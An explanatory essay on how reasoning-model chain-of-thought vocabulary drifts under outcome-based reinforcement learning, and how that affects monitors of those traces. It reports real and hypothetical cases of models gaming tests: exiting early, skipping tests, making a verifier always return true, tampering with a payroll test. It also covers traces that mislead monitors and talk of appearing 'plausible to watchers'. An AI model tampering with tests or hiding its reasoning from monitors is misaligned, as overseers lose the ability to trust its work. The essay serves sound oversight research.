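# Measuring vocabulary drift in model reasoning traces across reinforcement learning

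## Reasoning traces and how they are monitored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT), consists of hundreds or thousands of words of calculation, planning, false starts and checking. The model generates the trace one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. Developers and safety researchers read these traces, or have other models read them, to find out whether a model is cheating on its task or deceiving its user. This monitoring requires traces that a reader can understand, but their language can drift away from ordinary English over a long course of training. Corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text, has tools that could measure this drift.

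Measuring vocabulary drift requires the raw trace, but many companies show users only a summary. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that a summary may drop the hedging and backtracking of the original and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

### How training shapes the trace

A language model first learns ordinary language from large amounts of human text. Developers later train it to reason, often through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced that name for training on tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

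The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the developers sampled 16 responses from the model in training, R1-Zero. A rule-based checker gave credit for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning between the right tags. It ignored what stood between the tags. Each response then received a score relative to its group, called the advantage:

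A = (reward of this response − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the right responses more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. Over the training run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

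*ASTERISM* (2026), in a discussion of models that read images, explains that algorithms of this family give every token in a response the same advantage. A token is the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step. A stray word therefore gets as much credit as the line next to it that solved the problem.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, show formally how much freedom this leaves. Write x for the problem, z for the trace and y for the correct answer. The expected reward on a problem is then

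Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

where π(z | x) is the probability that the model writes trace z, π(y | x, z) is the probability that it then gives the correct answer, and the sum runs over all possible traces. If a passage of clear English and a string of private shorthand lead to the correct answer equally often, the model can swap one for the other at no cost in reward. For their proof Sullivan and Koller mix the starting model with an imaginary one that always gives the best answer but always puts in front of it the trace least probable in human language. As the imaginary model's share of the mixture grows, the reward goes up and the distance from human language grows without limit. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example texts, has a ceiling on that distance, because the examples fix the wording too.

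This result is about what the reward permits. Sullivan and Koller themselves say that RLVR need not cause drift, and many training set-ups include something that limits it. The objective in *Tulu 3* subtracts a penalty when the model departs from a reference copy of itself. The strength of this constraint varies a good deal between set-ups. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference changed along with the model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a run with no such penalty.

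### What a monitor does

A monitor reads a trace and flags signs of misconduct. It can be a person, or a second model when there are many traces to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when a response is flagged, a developer can block it, substitute a safer action or look more closely.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes monitoring a frontier model during training on coding tasks. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it found two ways to pass without solving the task. It could make the program quit before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that caused the testing framework to skip them. The researchers prompted GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for cheating. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cases when given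 only the trained model's actions and outputs, and 95% when also given the reasoning trace.

The extra signal was in plain English. One trace from a frontier run describes a genuine solution as "Hard" and then outlines a plan to "fudge" a verification function so that it always returns true. GPT-4o could read this without a glossary. However, the 95% figure comes from two crude hacks, which the researchers could count because a simple text search finds both in hindsight. Nobody has a comparable figure for the subtler cheats in the same run.

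### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how well a reader other than the model can follow a trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) grades it from 0 to 4, where 0 is gibberish or text in a different language from the prompt and 4 is text that the user can follow easily. Muddled reasoning can still score 4 if a reader can see how it is muddled.

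A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. Li and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful step. The model's internal activations must encode the step's content, and that encoding must help cause the output. Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly yet, because nobody can fully interpret the computation.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can identify safety-relevant properties of a model's behaviour, here by reading its traces. Researchers commonly score it by having a monitor predict one of these properties from the trace, as in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026). The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a specialist may be able to interpret a trace that GPT-4o cannot.

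In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding model to repair its payroll program until all the tests pass. The model tampers with the test for overtime pay instead of repairing the program. A second model reads the first model's reasoning trace to catch tampering.

Suppose the trace reads "overtime vantage red, marinade it, all green", and this model has come to use "marinade" to mean disabling a test. The trace is illegible to the payroll staff, but it still states the model's real plan, and the monitor still raises the alarm because its instructions include dozens of earlier tampering cases containing that word.

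Suppose a trace reads "This test is out of date, so I will switch it off". The trace is legible to staff, and the monitor flags the tampering. But the trace is unfaithful, because the test's age had no effect on the computation. Training had made the model switch off any test it could not pass, and it would have given some other reason for switching off a new test.

Monitoring can also fail when a trace is both legible and faithful. For example, a trace might read "Replace the expected overtime figures with the program's current output". This is clear English, and it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its action. The monitor passes it as routine maintenance, missing that a test which compares a program with its own output can never fail.

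Li and colleagues studied something close to this last case with real models. They asked a jury of three models to grade security analyses by a DeepSeek model, and gave the jury the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury matched the human grade exactly in 42% of the held-out cases, while grading every analysis "correct" would have matched it in 53%. Erasing an activation pattern associated with one of the stated reasoning steps changed 15 of 59 verdicts, against 5 to 11 when the researchers erased random patterns. This is weak evidence that the stated step contributed to the answer. In a second study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed under a hint from an authority, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the monitor's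 success may not have depended on the trace at all.

Odd vocabulary affects the legibility of a reasoning trace almost by definition. Whether it also affects faithfulness and monitorability is an empirical question, and answering it requires a measure of how much the vocabulary has changed.

### Counting words in traces

A corpus is a body of real text collected to represent a variety of language. The Brown Corpus, the first computerised one for linguistic research, held a million words of American English from 1961. Reasoning traces are also well suited to study as a corpus, because a training run produces them in enormous numbers and in machine-readable form, and each one comes from a known checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one point in training.

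Corpus linguists distinguish tokens, the running words of a text, from types, the different words in it. A well-known line from R1-Zero's training reads "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It has eleven tokens and nine types, since "wait" occurs three times. (A linguist's token is a whole word. The engineer's token may be only part of one, so the two ways of counting give different totals for the same trace.)

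A word count means little without a comparison. The texts under study are the target corpus, and the texts they are compared with are the reference corpus. The choice of reference can change the finding. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), reports that the word "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in traces from OpenAI's model o3 on science puzzles as in normal human text, and 6,943 times as frequent in its traces on puzzles about alignment. The word is far more common in both sets of traces than in human text, but the ratio between the two sets is only about 1.2, which leaves hardly any difference to explain. To find out what RLVR did, the natural reference is the same model's traces on the same problems from an earlier checkpoint.

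Counting words across many traces can reveal changes that a researcher would probably miss by reading a few. Suppose a word rises during training from one occurrence in 100,000 words to one in 10,000. A researcher who reads five 2,000-word traces at each checkpoint should expect to see it 0.1 times before the rise and once after, which is too few to notice a change. In ten million words from each checkpoint, it would appear about 100 times before and 1,000 times after. Readers also tend to remember the most bizarre passages, which may be the least typical.

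DeepSeek's developers counted reflective words in R1-Zero's responses over the course of training. Three experts chose ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. Dating this change required traces from throughout training, not just a few late ones. But responses also grew much longer, so a raw count would have risen even if the model's choice of words had stayed the same. The count also couldn't detect changes in words the experts hadn't thought to list.

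Word counts can also miss a change in the meaning of a familiar word. The usual remedy is a concordance, a list of every occurrence of a word with the text around it. OpenAI researchers took a similar approach in Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They classified the uses of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in o3's traces at each checkpoint. The words were rare early in training. Later they were more frequent, and more of the uses referred to an overseer or scoring system outside the scenario the model had been given. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms because they look so normal. The tally then showed when and how far the usage had shifted.

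### Departures from ordinary English

The most noticeable departure is the repetition of odd words. One o3 trace that 1a3orn quotes reads "but vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and then repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. Each word is in the dictionary, but the sequence makes no sense, at least to a human reader.

Familiar words used in new senses are harder to notice. In another o3 trace, the model writes of wanting "to appear plausible to watchers", apparently meaning whoever might be checking on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed an evaluation to other organisations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya comment that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI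 safety or evaluation. A simpler example comes from a small Llama model that Sullivan and Koller trained on school arithmetic. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog, less a 30% discount. The model writes that "The total cost of the dog is $100", although the problem gives no price for the dog, and still reaches the correct answer of $70. Counting word frequencies would not reveal anything unusual in that sentence.

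Reasoning traces can also become clipped and note-like. After RLVR, a small Gemma model in the same study began a word problem with "Chicken sausages are 38," while the version fine-tuned on written solutions had "Dylan bought 38 + 6 = 44 fish sausages." The first sentence reads like a person's notes and is easy to follow. Fragments from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions," are much harder to follow. The phrase "or test adapted to behavior," from a LessWrong discussion of *OpenAI: Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, falls in between. A commenter takes it to mean changing the test to match what the code already does, which is cheating, but the phrase is easy to skim past. However, that trace apparently comes from a run in which a monitor's reading of the trace affected the reward, so it is poor evidence about training on answers alone.

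R1-Zero's traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response, as in the invented line "so the 面积 [area] is 24, check again." For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, abandoning its principle of not scoring the trace. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing languages is drift in the full sense, since bilingual people do it all the time.

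People who have studied largely the same samples disagree about what they mean. Some see a warning that overseers are losing the ability to follow what models are doing. Others see ugly but mostly harmless habits that training happened to reinforce. A third group thinks the vocabulary doesn't matter, because a model can hide misconduct from a monitor in ordinary English. They disagree about whether changes in the wording of a trace are linked to changes in what a monitor can catch.

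## The view that drift is the default and a warning

Some researchers expect a model's language to drift under outcome-based training unless something prevents it. A reward for correct answers doesn't keep the reasoning readable, and the wording has plenty of time to change over a long training run. They see o3's odd vocabulary as an early sign of a problem that will grow as developers train for longer and on harder tasks.

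### Drift before reasoning models

The expectation of drift comes from experiments on much smaller models that had to communicate with each other. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators, then practised with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for the value of the items they won. When the researchers updated both agents, the agents' messages diverged from human language, so the researchers froze one agent and gave the other an update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. Even so, the trained agent was slightly worse at predicting human messages than an agent that had only imitated people. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 5.86, against 5.47 for the imitator. Lewis and colleagues cautioned that this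 might reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse language.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured a much larger change. They used two networks that could already translate. The first translated French image captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. The first network's reward depended only on the probability the second assigned to the correct German caption. The German rose from 16.30 to 24.51 on BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation, while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

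Most of the gain in German did not require the English to get worse. When the researchers froze the French-to-English network and trained only the other one, the German still reached 22.37. They also added two terms to the reward, one for fluent English and one for English that matched the picture. Using both terms kept the English score between 23.65 and 26.24, depending on which language model was used to score fluency, and also raised the German score to about 28.

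Rewarding fluency would not be enough by itself. Lee and colleagues give the invented example of an agent that sends "democracy is a political system" to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". The English is faultless, but a human reader would learn nothing about the animals.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, set out the different ways in which language can drift. In their game, a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick the right one. Both earn a reward if the listener succeeds. The researchers trained several speakers together with a partner, and then tested the speakers with human listeners on pairs of similar pictures:

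| Speaker | Success with its partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward alone, with no English to start from | 98% | 50% |
| Learned to write captions, with no reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Caption writer, then trained on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the original caption writer | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen caption writer, with reward used only to choose among 20 captions | 83% | 86% |

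People did no better than chance with the speaker trained on reward alone. That speaker had not started with English, so it shows what reward produces without a human starting point. The caption writer is better evidence of drift, because it became harder for people to understand after reward training. The penalty recovered some of the loss. Freezing the caption writer worked better still, because reward could then change only which caption the speaker chose.

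Lazaridou and colleagues use "structural drift" to mean a loss of fluency or grammar, such as one speaker's message "it is camping camping [...] camping". In "semantic drift", the message no longer fits what it describes, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. They used language models to measure structural drift by how probable the message was as English, and semantic drift by how probable it was as a description of the picture.

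Pragmatic drift, in which the speaker and its partner interpret a message in a way that a person would not, is harder to detect. To isolate this kind of drift, the researchers restricted a speaker to true captions that people had written. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and its partner still picked the right one. The pair had apparently settled on some extra meaning, perhaps the colour of the hat. When training changed only the speaker's choice of caption, people picked the right picture 92% of the time and the partner 88%. When training also changed how both agents processed the pictures, the partner's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. Tests of fluency and accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the captions were all true and written by people.

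A single reasoning model both writes the trace and reads it to produce the answer, and training changes how it does both. In that respect it resembles a speaker and listener that train together, with the human overseer left out. The comparison is limited because the speaker and listener were small networks describing simple pictures, while a modern model starts with far more training on human language.

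### From small agents to reasoning models

Korbak and colleagues applied this history to reasoning models in July 2025. They argue that before reasoning models, nearly all the pressure on a model's language came from data that people had written or judged. Outcome-based reinforcement learning lacks that human element, so it "might no longer incentivise legibility", particularly if developers scale it up. They compare the trace to a model's internal activations, since training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer.

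They also give a reason to expect readable traces. Pretraining on human text leaves a model with a strong tendency to use words as people do, which they call a "natural language prior". Because of how a transformer passes information forward, any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must go through the trace. So on hard tasks some of the reasoning has to appear there, by default in words that people can understand. They worry that the words could come to mean something else while still serving the same function in the model's reasoning. They present this as a risk for developers to track, without estimating how likely it is, and suggest going back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines.

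Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research who has read many of OpenAI's raw traces, thinks developers should expect semantic drift unless they intervene. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he suggests that reasoning has a lot of slack. For instance, models often copy out the whole question even though it is already in the prompt. Shorthand can build up there if nothing pushes the wording back towards standard English. He compares the resulting text to the notes on his phone.

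Schoen makes the argument in more detail in the LessWrong discussion of *The Unintelligibility Is Ours: Notes on Chain of Thought*. He attributes the extreme repetition in o3's traces, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", largely to safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on the trace itself. Capabilities training alone did not produce such extreme loops, but it did change what some words referred to, as he and Nitishinskaya reported for OpenAI. Dismissing the loops as a fault in safety training therefore doesn't explain the changes in meaning.

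Schoen thinks word meanings shift far enough to make misconduct harder to recognise, but he does not think models are inventing an alien language. He points out that people's private notes and the speech of isolated communities drift too. Those comparisons make drift plausible, but they don't show how quickly it should happen in a model trained on an enormous amount of standard English.

The view also doesn't depend on strange language being better for reasoning. The post's author argues that if o3's style is less efficient than English, commercial incentives and well-designed training should both work against it. Drift that is neither better nor worse for the task would not face that pressure. The author accepts that this is a separate threat, but considers it unlikely because of how developers train models before and between rounds of reinforcement learning.

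The main difficulty for Schoen's view is that models from other developers write much plainer traces than o3. He replies that those developers may have trained on the traces, deliberately or by accident, so their plain English is weak evidence about what happens by default. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he says that a very clean trace worries him more than a messy one, because someone may have trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. A critic in the LessWrong discussion asks what could count against this position. Nothing could if strange traces support it and plain ones suggest a hidden countermeasure.

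I think that objection would be hard to answer from published traces alone, since developers rarely disclose everything they did to produce them.

A controlled experiment could settle whether drift is the default by training a model on outcomes alone, leaving the trace unscored, and saving checkpoints throughout. If the language did not drift over a long run on hard tasks, Schoen's view would be wrong.

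### What Sullivan and Koller count as drift

Sullivan and Koller turned the argument into mathematics in October 2026. They imagine a distribution P that gives, for each problem x, the probability that a person would write any particular trace and answer. The model has its own distribution, π. They define language drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to π, averaged over problems:

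LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

KL divergence measures how poorly one set of probabilities stands in for another. For possible texts s, it is

D_KL(P ‖ π) = Σ_s P(s) · ln( P(s) / π(s) )

For each text, the measure takes the logarithm of the ratio of the human probability to the model's probability and weights it by how often people write that text. The sum over all texts is zero if the two distributions match exactly, and it is in nats if the logarithms are natural. Nobody can calculate the human distribution for real language, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown.

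The order of P and π matters because the weights come from P. The total becomes large when the model stops writing things that people write, but rises much less when the model starts writing things that people don't.

Suppose people solving a problem write either "Half of 40 is 20" or "40 divided by 2 is 20", equally often. A model writes the first sentence with probability 0.999 and the second with probability 0.001. Its drift is

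0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.999) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.001) ≈ −0.35 + 3.11 = 2.76 nats

If the second probability falls to one in a million, the drift rises to 6.21 nats. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, even though this model writes only clear, correct English.

Suppose a model writes gibberish 90% of the time and each of the two sentences 5% of the time. If people almost never write the gibberish, the drift is ln(0.5 / 0.05), or about 2.30 nats. By this definition, this model has drifted less than the model that is always clear.

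Swapping P and π would reverse the ranking. The clear model would then score at most 0.69 nats, while the other model would score about 18 nats if its gibberish were a single string that people write one time in a billion. The published definition mixes up loss of variety with loss of legibility, and an overseer cares mainly about legibility.

### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller's Theorem 1 is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They represent a training run as any sequence of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls. As the mixture's weight shifts to the imaginary model described earlier, the probability of every trace but its own approaches zero. People sometimes write those other traces, so the divergence grows without limit.

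The divergence would become infinite even if the imaginary model always wrote the most ordinary English trace available, because the other traces would still vanish. The proof also shows only that such a sequence of checkpoints exists, and Sullivan and Koller accept that no actual training algorithm need follow it. It remains true that a reward for the answer sets no limit on the wording.

Supervised fine-tuning does limit how far a model can drift from human language (Theorem 2). Here a run is a sequence of checkpoints whose cross-entropy on the example texts never rises. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence from the examples to the model plus a constant, so that divergence never exceeds its starting value. The divergence from human language to the examples is fixed. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the proof combines the two divergences using the largest ratio of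 a text's probability in human language to its probability among the examples.

That makes the limit finite, but it could be very large. If some trace is a million times rarer among the examples than in human writing, the ratio is at least a million, and the limit grows with the ratio. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular fine-tuning run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

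Theorem 3 is the most worrying because it implies that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. The proof starts with a perfect model, which always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite and no cap can include it. Mixing a little of the perfect model into the best model within a given cap raises the reward, so the mixture must lie outside that cap. Its drift is still finite, so a looser cap would include it.

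The definition of drift covers the answer as well as the trace, so this result doesn't show that developers must give up some performance to keep traces readable. Suppose people give the correct answer to a problem, 70, nine times in ten and answer 60 otherwise, whatever they wrote beforehand. A model that writes exactly the same traces as people, equally often, but answers 70 in 99.9% of cases has a drift of about 0.37 nats. At 99.9999%, its drift is about 1.06 nats, and it keeps growing as the mistakes disappear, even though the traces stay the same.

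Sullivan and Koller concede that a change in the answers alone is enough for Theorem 3, but maintain that this is still language drift. They argue that human traces on a problem people struggle with mostly lead to wrong answers, so a model that writes such a trace and then answers correctly must be using the words differently. That would be bad for an overseer, who would be reading an argument for the wrong answer. But some people do solve hard problems, and a model could learn to write only the kind of trace those people write. Its drift would still grow without limit, because it would no longer reproduce everyone else's failed attempts.

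The theorem also doesn't show how much reward a model would lose under a given cap. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested it, though they note that DeepSeek lost some performance when it rewarded its model for keeping to one language. In the translation experiment by Lee and colleagues, however, constraints on the English improved the German. This is consistent with Theorem 3, which concerns the best model that could exist under each cap. Real training stops well short of that model, so a constraint can help by steering training away from poor solutions.

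### New tasks and the pull of the starting model

The theorems do not establish when drift will happen, so Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that it happens when the task is new to the base model (the model before this training). To earn reward on such a task, the model has to develop reasoning that it could not already produce. They suggest that new ways of writing emerge along with the new reasoning because nothing constrains the wording.

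Other evidence suggests that a model's language should stay close to where it began. Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions with little KL divergence from the starting model, a principle called RL's Razor. Yue and colleagues found that RLVR mostly draws out reasoning patterns that the base model already has, which researchers call behaviour sharpening.

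Sullivan and Koller fit this evidence into their hypothesis. If a model can solve a task by sharpening what it already does, that is the nearest solution, and it should cause little drift. On a new task, the model can't do this. That explains why its reasoning would have to change, but it doesn't fully explain why its wording would, since the nearest solution to a new problem might well be a new argument in the same plain English.

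They tested the hypothesis by training three small base models on school arithmetic. These models tended to answer a question and then invent more questions, and only the last answer was scored. Before training, the Qwen model gave the right answer first in 41% of cases and last in another 20%. RLVR raised its score to 79%, and about two-thirds of that improvement came from learning to stop. The Llama model gave the right answer first or last in 8% of cases before training and scored 23% afterward, and the Gemma model went from 3% to 12%, so both had to learn something new. As predicted, the RLVR versions of Llama and Gemma produced traces that were harder for other models to follow than those of the fine-tuned versions, but the RLVR version of Qwen did not.

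These runs come close to the experiment that would test Schoen's claim, because the reward depended only on the final answer, and they give the claim some support. However, they cover only three models and one dataset, so some other difference between Qwen and the rest could explain the pattern. They also compare two kinds of training and do not track how the language changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. The drift was mild, closer to calling a grooming bill "the total cost of the dog" than to o3's stranger traces.

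If the hypothesis is right, drift will be greatest on problems that models cannot yet solve and that have few human solutions to imitate, which is where developers most need RLVR. A researcher could check this within a single training run. They would group the problems beforehand by how often the base model solves them, then compare how much the vocabulary changes on each group at later checkpoints, using traces of similar length. The vocabulary should change most on problems the base model could not solve and hardly at all on those it could.

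## The view that odd vocabulary is mostly harmless

Other researchers think the odd vocabulary in o3's traces is an accident of how OpenAI trained a few models. They think most of it plays no part in the model's reasoning, so an overseer who skips it loses little. They also expect better training to remove it, because the models' performance doesn't depend on it.

### Six possible causes

1a3orn argues that people settle too quickly on one explanation for strange traces, usually that the model is developing a more efficient language. That is one of six possible causes in the typology, and several could operate at once:

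| Possible cause | Expected pattern in the text | Expected effect of removing the odd words |
|---|---|---|
| New and better language: the words help the model reason | Word frequencies like those of human languages | Large loss of performance |
| Residue ("spandrels"): the words happened to accompany success | No need for human-like frequencies | Little or no loss |
| Context refresh: filler breaks up a repetitive line of thought | Large blocks of odd text, with less of it in models that can use tools | Some loss |
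| Deliberate obfuscation: the model hides its reasoning from overseers | More odd text when a person is likely to be checking | No prediction |
| Natural drift: the wording wanders at random | No prediction | No loss from penalising odd wording in training |
| Conflicting habits ("shards"): two learned routines interfere | More odd text on unusual questions, but no large rise over training | No prediction |

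The frequency pattern in the first row is the Zipf–Mandelbrot law. If r is a word's rank from most to least common, its frequency is roughly

f(r) = C / (r + b)^a

where C, a and b are constants fitted to the text. With a = 1 and b = 0, the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, and the third is a third as frequent. A poor fit would count against a new language, but a good fit would prove little. Even random typing gives a similar curve if the space bar is one of the keys.

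Context refresh is the least obvious of the six. Unlike a person, a model that is stuck can't go for a walk and can only write more text. In one o3 trace that 1a3orn quotes, the model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, then writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and returns to the task. If filler sometimes helps the model try another approach, training will reward it even though it means nothing.

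1a3orn finds it hard to believe that models deliberately obscure their reasoning unless training acts on the trace itself. The word "marinade" was also slightly more common in o3's traces on science puzzles than on alignment puzzles, where the model had more reason to hide something.

Residue, context refresh and conflicting habits would all be fairly harmless, since the odd text has no content for an overseer to miss. Natural drift might not be, because random changes in wording could still leave real reasoning in words that nobody else understands. The cause could also change during training. 1a3orn suggests that odd words might begin as residue, persist because they refresh the context, and end up carrying reasoning. Evidence that they are useless at one checkpoint therefore may not apply to the next.

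Removing the words may not cleanly separate these causes either, because a small drop in performance would be compatible with both residue and context refresh. In the comments on 1a3orn's post, the researcher Arun Jose suggests that odd tokens could be "vestigially useful". Their meaning would contribute nothing, but each token would give the network another round of computation for reasoning, so Jose would expect performance to fall a little without them. He adds that a model might also do worse because the edited trace no longer looks like its own writing.

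### How a useless word earns credit

1a3orn compares residue to the red socks an athlete wears to every important game after winning in them. Reinforcement learning is even less selective than the athlete, because it gives the same credit to everything in a successful attempt.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The success rate is one in four, as in the earlier example with 16 responses, so the advantages are about +1.73 for a correct attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. The word "marinade" appears once in a correct attempt and once in a wrong one. Its net push is 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15, even though it had nothing to do with the answer.

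A useless word wouldn't be this fortunate on average. If it turns up in two of the eight attempts at random, there are 28 equally likely pairs:

| Where the word appears | Number of pairs | Net push |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct attempts | 1 | +3.46 |
| One correct and one wrong | 12 | +1.15 |
| Two wrong attempts | 15 | −1.15 |

The average over all 28 pairs is zero. So a useless word needs either luck or a link with good reasoning to become common.

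Luck could explain a few odd words in a large vocabulary. Over 100 problems like this one, the pushes on a useless word would typically add up to about 13 above or below zero. Among 1,000 such words, one or two would end up nearly 40 above zero by chance. This estimate ignores the fact that a word that gains also becomes more frequent, and so has more chances to gain or lose. If luck were the only cause, a training run with a different random seed should produce different odd words.

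A link with good reasoning works differently. Suppose the model checks its work in half of its attempts. It succeeds in 40% of the attempts with a check and 10% of those without. "Marinade" appears in half of the attempts with a check and never in the others. On average, each attempt containing the word receives

0.4 × 1.732 − 0.6 × 0.577 ≈ +0.35

But attempts with a check and no "marinade" receive the same average reward, so training reinforces checking rather than the word itself. The word still becomes more common because it appears beside half of the checks. If checks spread from 50% to 90% of attempts, "marinade" spreads from 25% to 45%. A researcher could look for this by counting the word per check instead of per thousand words. A rising rate per check would point to luck or to some real use for the word.

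In a remark that Schoen quotes in the comments on 1a3orn's post, Meta's developers report that when they trained a model to write code, gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training. Later it can increase, "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially on software engineering tasks where the model works through many steps with tools. The increase on these tasks fits residue better than context refresh, since a model with tools has other ways to get unstuck.

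Meta discarded any attempt that contained a rare token that the model had given a probability below about one in a million, and the gibberish stopped increasing. This supports the claim that developers can get rid of nonsense with fairly simple measures. However, once a habit is well established, the model gives the odd word a high probability, so the filter would not catch it.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

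The best-measured case of a harmless verbal habit comes from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit was concentrated in one optional personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

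To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with the creature words higher. OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions.

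OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention them more often. Developers then used some of its outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

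So a word can spread well beyond the setting that rewarded it without being useful, and a later model can learn it from examples. The parallel with o3 is limited, though, because the goblins appeared in answers to users, not in reasoning traces, and the reward signal scored the style of the text directly. RLVR scores only the outcome, so the case does not show that a word can become common merely by accompanying correct answers.

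OpenAI's method would transfer to reasoning traces more easily than its conclusion would. For each problem, a researcher could compare the average reward of attempts with and without "marinade". If the averages were the same, any rise in the word's frequency would probably be due to chance. If attempts with the word earned higher rewards on average, the word would be correlated with success, but it might not have contributed to it.

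### Comparing models from different companies

The critic nostalgebraist, who asked what could count against Schoen's position, argues in the same LessWrong discussion that o3 is far stranger than models from other companies, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Some of these are more capable than o3, and some probably went through more reinforcement learning. If strong reasoning required strange language, or if long training always produced it, their traces should be at least as strange.

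R1-Zero is a particularly useful comparison because its reward did not depend on how its reasoning was worded. Its traces mixed languages, but nostalgebraist remembers them as much more legible than o3's.

nostalgebraist suspects that the starting point matters more than the amount of training. A model that already writes readable traces when reinforcement learning begins may simply go on doing so. Developers often create that starting point by fine-tuning a new model on an older model's traces, which could pass on a bad style as easily as a good one. GPT-5 shares some of o3's oddest words, including "illusions", and two models would be unlikely to arrive at the same ones independently. If GPT-5 learned them from o3's traces, the two models provide one piece of evidence for drift, not two.

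An experiment could separate the effect of a model's starting point from the effect of reinforcement learning. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a base model on plain traces and another on traces like o3's, then give both the same reinforcement learning without scoring the wording. If nostalgebraist is right, the copy fine-tuned on plain traces should keep writing plainly.

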